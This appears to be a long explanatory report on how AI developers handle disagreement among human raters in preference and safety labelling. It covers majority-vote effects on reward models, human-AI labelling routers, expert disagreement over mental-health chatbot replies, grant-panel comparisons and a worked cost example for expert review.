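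Suppose two of three raters prefer the witty comeback. If the developer keeps all three votes, the best gap between the two responses' scores is ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds probability that a rater prefers the comeback. Keeping only the majority label makes training push the scores apart exactly as if all three raters had agreed. If four raters split evenly, the best gap is 0 when all the votes are kept, but a developer who wants a single winner has to break the tie arbitrarily or discard the comparison.

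A reward model learns from many similar comparisons, and the majority will favor the other answer in some of them, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If two thirds of all raters prefer witty answers, the majority of three random raters will prefer them 74% of the time, and a model trained on majority labels will learn an average reward gap of about 1.05 instead of 0.69. With five raters per comparison, those figures rise to 79% and 1.33. A developer who pays for more votes but keeps only the majority label therefore gets a more exaggerated preference.

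### Ten reasons to prefer different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets for which they had every rater's vote. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even though the researchers left out those on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

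The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement after examining 100 disputed comparisons from each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more comparisons from each dataset by cause.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
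| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a single comparison can have several causes. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In another, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

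The samples are so small that a share of 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, as the linguist did for offensive tweets, and their agreement with each other was about the same (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, the general picture is convincing. More than three quarters of the disputes involved matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of the request, and a senior reviewer has no special knowledge of how long an answer someone else would prefer.

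Errors are different because a fact-checker can settle whether an answer is wrong. A developer could ask raters to mark any error they notice and escalate only the disputes where a rater has marked one.

Some splits among raters may not reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people rated harmful content on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. In small groups like those developers typically use, removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of raters can matter as much as the method of combining their votes. But consistent raters aren't necessarily right, and the study leaves open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

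### Reward models that don't notice the dispute

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the two datasets to see whether disputed comparisons would get smaller gaps between the two answers' rewards. With majority labels from MultiPref, the model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 79.8% on disputed comparisons and 78.6% on those with high agreement. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 66.3% and 66.9%, so it didn't separate the two groups as it should have. Using the size of the gap to find disputed comparisons worked slightly worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49.

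A modified reward model was better at finding disputes. It predicts an average score and a spread for each answer, and training matches these to the whole range of raters' responses, including ties and slight preferences. An answer full of headings could have a high average and a wide spread because some raters love it and others can't stand it. On MultiPref, this model picked the raters' preferred answer about as often as the ordinary model did (66.4% compared with 66.3%), and its AUC for finding disputes rose to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUC of 0.648, but its accuracy was about two points lower.

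Such a model could flag likely disputes when a developer has only one label per comparison, as Raghu and colleagues' model did for retinal photographs. At these AUCs it would miss many disputes, so it is better suited to choosing where to collect more votes than to deciding which comparisons to drop.

AI judges are as decisive as ordinary reward models. On MultiPref, a language model that could also declare a tie picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed comparisons and 73.1% of those with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in a popular chatbot benchmark. In 21 of them, some answers complied with the request and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred compliance every time. In six cases, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other answer in five. A developer who sends such comparisons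 to an AI judge will get a definite label, but it may reflect only the judge's own preferences.

### Predicting which human labels are worth buying

AI labels cost much less than human ones, and many comparisons don't need a person. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router that divides the work between the two. They collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 comparisons, the dataset that became MultiPref. The router then works in four steps:

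1. It describes each comparison by features such as the length of the prompt, how similar the two answers are, how many requirements the user set and how much of a safety concern the request raises.
2. The researchers train reward models on different mixes of human and AI labels and measure each one's score on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.
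3. A quadratic regression learns to predict that score from the number of comparisons with each feature that went to people.
4. The router simulates many other mixes, predicts their scores without training anything, and chooses the mix with the highest prediction.

In a hypothetical example, the regression might estimate that human labels for the first 1,000 moderately complex prompts raise the score by two points and the next 1,000 by only half a point. The squared terms in the formula allow for such diminishing returns. The router would then search for a feature on which the second 1,000 human labels would raise the score more.

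Reward models trained on the chosen mix scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. The gain was 2–3% in a second test, where the reward model selected the best of several answers written by a chatbot. In an article with the same title, Miranda (2024) reports that a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human version of MultiPref, and that three other datasets showed similar patterns.

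Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple examples don't need human labels, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model. If so, sending the hardest comparisons to ordinary crowd workers wastes money, and those comparisons should either go to an expert or get no human label.

The router selects comparisons for human labeling by predicted benefit, not by whether raters disagree about them. It may leave a comparison that splits people evenly to GPT-4, and send people one they would all agree on because GPT-4 tends to get that kind wrong. This makes sense when the aim is a better reward model at a lower price. But benefit here means performance on RewardBench, which has one correct answer per comparison, so a mix of labels that captured real differences in taste would not score higher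 for doing so. The results also depend on GPT-4 as the AI rater. A developer who uses a newer model would have to train reward models on new mixes to find out how many human labels are still worth buying.

### Giving people the cases that the AI is unsure about

A simpler way to divide the work is to accept the AI's label when the AI is confident and have people label the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters judged as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict as its label. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that label.

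Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human labels for those sentences and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is small because people saw only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. By these figures, the AI mislabelled about 236 sentences and was confident about some 125 of them, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. Setting the threshold with human labels, as Jung and colleagues do, can limit how many such errors get through but can't identify them.

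The researchers then tried to help people with the 280 difficult sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. In ten parallel experiments, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. A list of search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

Showing people the AI's verdict with its reasoning made them rely on the AI too much. When the AI was right, people who saw both were right up to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. In another version, people read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance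 but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored both arguments.

The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who saw the quotations. Part of the gain over 89.3% probably came from practice, because the researchers collected these votes in a later round from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In another round after that, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI with unassisted people then gave 90.3%, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve. A developer with a stable team of raters may do better to invest in training them than in an assistant.

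### People who stop checking when the AI sounds sure

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) is an economics paper on the same division of work. In its first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when that estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

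Saving effort on the easy cases is reasonable if people then follow the AI, but these participants often didn't. They would have been more accurate if they had copied every confident prediction. When the AI was undecided, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. A second experiment with 2,000 people compared five ways to divide the work. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

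| Who judges the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% |
| People, who see a rough estimate with three levels | 72.5% |
| People, who see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People, who don't see an estimate for each statement | 68.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements made a difference of only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

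People did worse than the AI on confident cases more because they trusted their own judgement too much than because they put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model of how people combine the evidence, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

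In the Google DeepMind study, people relied too much on the AI for sentences where it was unsure and often wrong. In the economists' study, participants relied on it too little, mainly when it was confident and usually right. Both results favour having people judge only the uncertain cases, without showing them the AI's verdict.

The share of statements worth sending to people is shrinking. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web search. That arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve on the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the reference label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked.

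These limits apply to facts. When raters split over whether a comeback is funny, an AI's confidence can at best predict what most people would say, and only people can supply the correct answer. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

### Calling a stronger judge during training

The methods so far choose raters before the reward model is finished. Afterwards, the chatbot begins to write answers unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. A large reasoning model would judge these answers better, but running it on every pair would slow training too much. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the stronger judge only for some pairs.

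In one system, the chatbot generates four answers to each prompt, and a small reward model compares every pair. An answer's advantage is its average lead over the other three. If it leads them by 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6, its advantage is 0.3, and training makes such answers slightly more likely. The reward model also estimates how far each pair is from its training examples. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to decide which answer is better or whether they are tied, and uses that verdict instead of the small model's score.

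On RewardBench, both versions consulted the judge equally often, one for the most uncertain pairs and the other for pairs chosen at random. Comparing them shows how much the selection contributes.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
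| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

On a harder benchmark, where the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time, sending the judge the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for an equal number of random pairs. However, the judge takes longer on difficult pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as judging a random 42.5%. At equal time, accuracy was 90.6% with uncertain pairs and 89.1% with random pairs, a smaller but still worthwhile lead of 1.5 points.

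The chatbots trained with these systems differed less. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% when about 18% of pairs, chosen at random, went to the judge, and 29.8% when about as many uncertain pairs did. The order was the same on a second test, but on a third, one of the random versions tied for first. Differences this small could partly be due to chance, so the evidence that uncertainty routing finds the right pairs is stronger than the evidence that it produces a better chatbot.

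Xu and colleagues separate two reasons to doubt a reward model's preference between two answers. A small gap between the answers' scores can mean that people would disagree about which is better, and a stronger judge can't remove that doubt. A large distance from the training data means that the reward model has seen few similar examples, which a stronger judge can make up for, so only distance sends a pair to the stronger judge. For example, if raters often split over witty comebacks in the training data, the reward model scores a new pair of comebacks itself unless the answers are unfamiliar.

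Once the system has called the judge, it treats a verdict for either answer as nearly certain. If that means 99%, for example, the gap becomes 4.6, far larger than the 0.69 that fits a 2–1 split. The judge can avoid this by declaring a tie, but the one Zhang and colleagues tested seldom did so when people disagreed. Unfamiliar answers that would divide people could therefore have a very strong influence on training. Asking the judge several times and using the share of its verdicts as a probability would reduce that influence, but it would cost more.

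### What companies have disclosed

Before Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, public preference datasets had either one rater per comparison or a single combined label, so they did not show where raters disagreed. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. Discarding these examples avoids teaching a reward model false certainty, but the model must then score answers to the questions that divide people most without having trained on any examples of them. More public datasets later recorded how raters split, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained reward models on four of them, the largest with about 40,000 comparisons.

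Jain and colleagues write that AI raters are currently trained on people's input and evaluated using people's judgements. OpenAI's comparison of its Model Spec with public rankings left disagreements among the participants for later research. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a working labelling system in online retail. One model answers easy items quickly, another reasons before answering harder ones, and people label the items on which both models are unreliable. The paper treats the human label as correct, while acknowledging that people can be inconsistent on subjective rules.

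These accounts don't reveal how many raters judge each comparison behind a leading chatbot, what share of comparisons they disagree on, or whether a split leads to another review, a soft label or deletion. Research by a company's staff doesn't show what the company does in production either. Xu and several colleagues worked at Amazon, for instance, but tested their router on public data with openly available models. An outsider who finds that a chatbot always gives long answers or witty comebacks can't tell whether nearly all its raters preferred them or only a narrow majority did, with the other votes left out of the training labels. The difference matters most for sensitive requests, where even trained experts may keep disagreeing about the right reply.

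## Psychiatrists who disagree about chatbot replies

People in distress often turn to general-purpose chatbots, and developers ask clinicians to judge whether the replies are safe. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much such experts agree. They wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and eating disorders, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and discussing practice ratings, then scored all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model had generated them.

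Each scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies). Researchers commonly call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor.

| Factor | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Intraclass correlation |
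|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

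In the figures Jafari and colleagues report, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, slightly more than about those on suicidal thoughts. The three scores lay on average 0.602 points from their mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD, so the topics differed by at most about a seventh of a point. Jafari and colleagues say that replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, and seven of the ten most disputed replies did concern those subjects.

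### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Expert B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, Expert C rated a reply highly on boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

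Few replies did so, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2 for boundaries. The differences between the three psychiatrists' average scores on this factor would alone put scores 0.69 points from the mean, and the measured distance was about 0.77. Most of the disagreement about boundaries therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which random error would not produce.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, worse than chance, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one rater scored a reply high, others systematically scored it low. A constant gap between raters can by itself produce a negative value. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they always differ by two points, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set differ only about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, although the raters never rank two replies in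 opposite orders. This gap doesn't matter if raters only have to say which of two replies is better, but it determines the result if the developer sets a pass mark.

On the harm scale, 5 means no harm, so Expert C considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, although the paper presents Expert C as the rater who saw the most danger. Expert C did find the replies weak on empathy and boundaries. The three outlooks are still plausible explanations for the disagreement, although the psychiatrists described them only after rating. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a second time.

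### What a more specific checklist can settle

Some of the dispute about boundaries probably came from the rubric. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a score of 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide whether the missing disclaimer or the lack of overstepping mattered more. A developer could instead ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps. Psychiatrists should rarely disagree about the first question. They may still disagree about whether a reply needs to say it comes from an AI, but the developer can decide that once for all replies.

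*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used a checklist of this kind. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations by marking specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. These marks were converted into ratings on five dimensions of safety, with an alpha of 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings. Another 113 split 2–1, and the most highly trained of the three, a psychologist, dissented on only seven of them, so letting the psychologist settle these splits would have changed seven labels.

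The conditions favoured agreement. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the checklist, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. If a clinician saw no sign of risk, the form marked four of the five dimensions as not relevant, so one shared judgement could count as five agreements. By contrast, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians rated single exchanges for concerning behaviour and agreed about as weakly as the psychiatrists, with an intraclass correlation of 0.31. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the checklist's effect, but they show that low agreement among clinicians isn't inevitable.

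### The choice of expert decides the label

Suppose a reply recommends seeing a therapist but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Expert A gives it a 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it a 2. If the developer sends such splits to a senior psychiatrist, whether the reply passes depends on which expert that person agrees with. The average is 3, which in the rubric is the score for a reply that has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive. Neither expert judged the reply that way, and a model trained on that score would learn a standard that neither holds.

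Averaging more experts' ratings would make the average more stable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a developer would need 32 psychiatrists for a reliability of 0.75 on boundaries and eight for the same reliability on active listening. Another 32 psychiatrists with the same mix of outlooks would then produce similar averages, but these would still be compromises that perhaps none of them would use with a patient.

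Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help. They argue that one expert would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy, and that agreement reached through long discussion might reflect conformity instead of professional judgement. They did not test this, but research on grant applications offers a comparison, because funders sometimes give the same proposals to separate panels.

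### Agreement within a panel and between panels

In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health to judge 25 real proposals in four panels. In each panel, three reviewers scored each proposal alone from 1 (best) to 9, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its proposals. After discussion, average agreement (alpha) within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

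The 0.23 includes proposals that panels never discussed, which makes the second comparison less striking. On the discussed proposals alone, agreement between panels was already about zero before discussion. There is some evidence that the panels then moved apart, since the gap between their average scores for the same proposal widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but this rests on 12 proposals (*p* = 0.051). It is safer to conclude that discussion created agreement among members of the same panel without bringing different panels into agreement.

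For example, the assigned reviewers in two of the panels gave one proposal an average score of exactly 3.0 before the meetings. In the first panel, all three reviewers settled on 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given such serious concerns, and the three changed to 5 one after another. The second panel's reviewers stayed at 3.

Other studies mostly agree that discussion has limited effects. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels judged the same 65 proposals and discussion did not improve reliability. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Changing who sits on the panel may matter more. In *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a funder added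 patients and other stakeholders to its scientific reviewers, and only 13 of the original top 25 proposals stayed in the top 25. There are exceptions, such as *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, in which reviewers of European research fellowships and networks agreed closely both before and after their meetings.

Grant reviewers may differ in strictness as the psychiatrists did. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a team member who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent but that reviewers had no common way of converting the number of weaknesses into a score.

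A much larger study seems to contradict this, but its estimate may understate the role of strictness. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. It measured how far each score lay from the proposal's average, regardless of direction, so a reviewer who is always a point too generous looks the same as one who is always a point too harsh.

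The retina specialists' separate panels agreed much more closely, probably because they could point to evidence such as a red dot. A developer can test whether panels would agree as closely about chatbot replies by giving the same 50 replies to two panels of clinicians. If each panel reaches agreement through discussion but the two sets of labels differ, each panel has only settled on its own convention.

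### When several answers are acceptable

Some disputes arise only because raters have to choose a single winner. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to questions about local life, such as whether an employee should show solidarity with Gaza at work. Three people judged three replies to each question and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two replies. On 44 questions, no single reply was accepted most often, so picking one winner would have meant breaking a tie.

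Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign of consensus that is hidden when only one reply is chosen as the winner. The figure could also result from raters being generous. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more replies accepted by a majority. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of consensus. In the Gaza example, all three accepted practical advice, and two gave sensible reasons for also accepting a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

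The method is useful even if the percentage isn't, because asking raters whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better would show when they are choosing between two good answers. If most raters accept both the witty comeback to "Nice to see you finally learned to read" and the advice to ignore the remark, an expert has nothing to correct, and the developer can let the chatbot give either answer.

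### Ratings with no stable view behind them

A rater may also have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times.

The researchers judged that the ratings reflected no view at all in 25 of the 44 cases, and they recommend dropping such ratings or giving them less weight. In 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A better question may help in these cases. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion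 about the task, which calls for a clearer interface or better screening. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers inferred these causes from the content. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

Repeating items, as Abercrombie and colleagues propose, can expose such ratings, but it won't detect raters who consistently interpret a criterion in their own way. Expert C would probably give the same replies a 2 again, which would be good evidence that the expert has a settled standard.

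### What to do with a dispute that remains

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each factor and combining scores only where agreement is adequate. None of their eight factors meets the usual threshold, so a developer would first have to break the factors into more specific questions. They also suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits the product. This could work for a crisis line, but the developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

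*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to make the choice of judges explicit. The model learns from each rater's labels and predicts how that person would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each one and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

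Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments, giving non-White raters 2.9 times and non-binary raters 31.5 times their representation in the original data. These juries produced the 14% change in classifications that Munir and colleagues cite. The experiment shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Whoever designs the jury still decides whose views count. The method also needs many raters with known characteristics, so three psychiatrists would be far too few.

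A developer can instead have the chatbot act more cautiously on subjects that divide experts, or pass the conversation to a person, as Jafari and colleagues also propose. But the experts may disagree about what is cautious. A stock disclaimer might satisfy Expert C, while Expert B might think it gives the user a reason to leave. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that ending a supportive conversation too readily could most harm people with little access to professional care. All three experts might accept a reply that gives the number of a crisis line and continues the conversation.

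Whatever the developer chooses, the record should preserve the dispute. Crowd workers' "irresolvable" option shows that a disagreement remained, but not what each side thought. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before rating, and storing it with their scores. For the reply that recommends a therapist, the record could then contain a 4 from a psychiatrist who puts avoiding harm first and a 2 from one who requires an explicit reminder. As with a rewritten rule, the record should also name who made the final choice, and for which product. If the company later builds a service for different users, it can reconsider that choice without asking the psychiatrists to start again.

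## What the cases share, where they differ and what escalation costs

The cases come from hospitals, crowd-work websites, social media platforms and AI laboratories, but most have the same parts. Something triggers a further review, the review adds something that the first raters lacked, and researchers compare the result with a standard. The table shows one study from each case.

| Case | Trigger | Share escalated | Who reviews | What the review adds | Measured gain | What counts as correct |
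|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans (Krause and colleagues) | Three specialists' grades differ | At least 6% | The same specialists, together | Lesions that a colleague overlooked | Finds the 11.9% of referable cases that the vote missed | The panel's own consensus |
| Mammograms in Norway (Martiniussen and colleagues) | Only one of two radiologists flags the scan | 7.4% | The same two, sometimes with a third | Discussion of the suspicious area | 697 cancers, 23% of those found at screening | A cancer diagnosis |
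| Difficult sentences (Drapeau and colleagues) | A worker's answer conflicts with a stored argument | No overall figure | The worker who disagrees | A written argument for the other answer | 84% right, against 58% for a vote at the same cost | The guidelines' answer, always yes |
| Tutoring labels (He and colleagues) | Six models disagree | 1.8% (120 of 6,595) | Two education experts | Knowledge of what each label means | Models' accuracy rises from 53.4% to 64.9% | Labels the experts had agreed on earlier |
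| Platform decisions in the EU (Pingen) | A user complains | 165 million decisions in two years | The platform's appeals procedure | The user's explanation | About 30% reversed | The second reviewer's reading of the rules |
| Safety images (Liu and colleagues) | Three copies of a model split | 9.7% to debate, 2.8% to stronger judges | The same copies, then stronger models | Opposing arguments, then greater ability | 24.5% of unsafe images missed, against 29.7% with ordinary examples | A public benchmark's labels |
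| Pairs of chatbot answers (Xu and colleagues) | The pair is unlike the training examples | 24.1% in one setting | A larger reasoning model | Greater ability | 90.6% right, against 88.2% for random pairs | A public benchmark's labels |
| Replies to people in distress (Jafari and colleagues) | None tested | None | Nobody | Nothing | Not measured | No agreed answer |

Review helped most clearly when it brought in information that the other raters could check, such as the position of a lesion or a rule about national office. The psychiatrists had no such information to add because all three had read the same replies and rubric.

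The gains can't be ranked because the standards used to measure them differ too much. Only the Norwegian programme could use further medical tests to check whether the women it recalled had cancer. The other cases relied on labels or rulings on the same images and texts the raters saw, and in the retinal study the standard came from the review itself.

The studies also measured resource use in different units, such as experts' hours, judges' votes and seconds of computing time. An invented example shows how to work out the price of a corrected label.

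### The price of a corrected label

A developer wants harassment labels for 10,000 comments, of which 80% are easy to label and 20% are hard. Three crowd workers label each comment at $0.50 a label. Each worker is right 95% of the time on easy comments and 40% of the time on hard ones. An expert charges $20 a comment and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The workers and the expert make their errors independently of one another.

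| Procedure | Total cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $15,000 | 86.5% |
| Majority vote, with the expert deciding every split | $66,600 | 94.4% |
| Expert labels everything, without the crowd | $200,000 | 95.0% |

The workers split on 2,580 comments, or 25.8%. Reviewing these costs $51,600 and adds 792 correct labels, or about $65 per added correct label. If the expert were right only 80% of the time, each one would cost about $127.

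Sending the other 7,420 comments to the expert would cost a further $148,400. The expert would correct 411 mistakes that all three workers had made but mislabel 349 comments that the workers had labelled correctly, for a net gain of 62 correct labels at about $2,400 each.

### Errors that every rater makes

After the expert has decided the splits, 562 labels are still wrong. The expert made 129 of these mistakes. The other 433 are unanimous errors, which account for 4.3 of the remaining 5.6 percentage points of error. No disagreement trigger can detect them, so the developer has to check a random sample of the unanimous comments.

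About 5.8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, so a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Expert review of a sample of 300 costs $6,000, and the sample would contain 17 or 18 errors. An expert who is right 95% of the time would reject about 31 of the 300 labels, including about 14 correct ones. Showing those 31 to a second expert costs another $620, and both experts would reject 16 or 17, nearly all of them real errors.

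Correcting 16 labels hardly changes the dataset, but those labels can reveal a pattern. If most of them belong to sarcastic comments, the developer can send all sarcastic comments to the expert, whether or not the workers agreed. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that AI judges share.

The size of the audit depends on its purpose. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best rate of random human checks for estimating a model's average score. That rate depends on how much an AI rating costs relative to a human one, and on how large the AI's errors are relative to the spread of the human labels. A developer who doesn't know the size of the errors needs a small pilot audit first.

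Unanimous errors can be common when the raters are AI models. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small language model answer each question from a medical exam eight times. All eight first answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) the answer was wrong. Eight answers from one model are less independent than labels from eight people, so the rate would probably be lower in a human crowd.

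Wang and colleagues then looked for signs of error that don't depend on the vote. They compared the reasons behind the eight answers, since a model that has learned the answer should keep giving compatible reasons. They also searched for documents that contradicted the answer and asked the model again. The model dropped 14.0–26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones, depending on the test.

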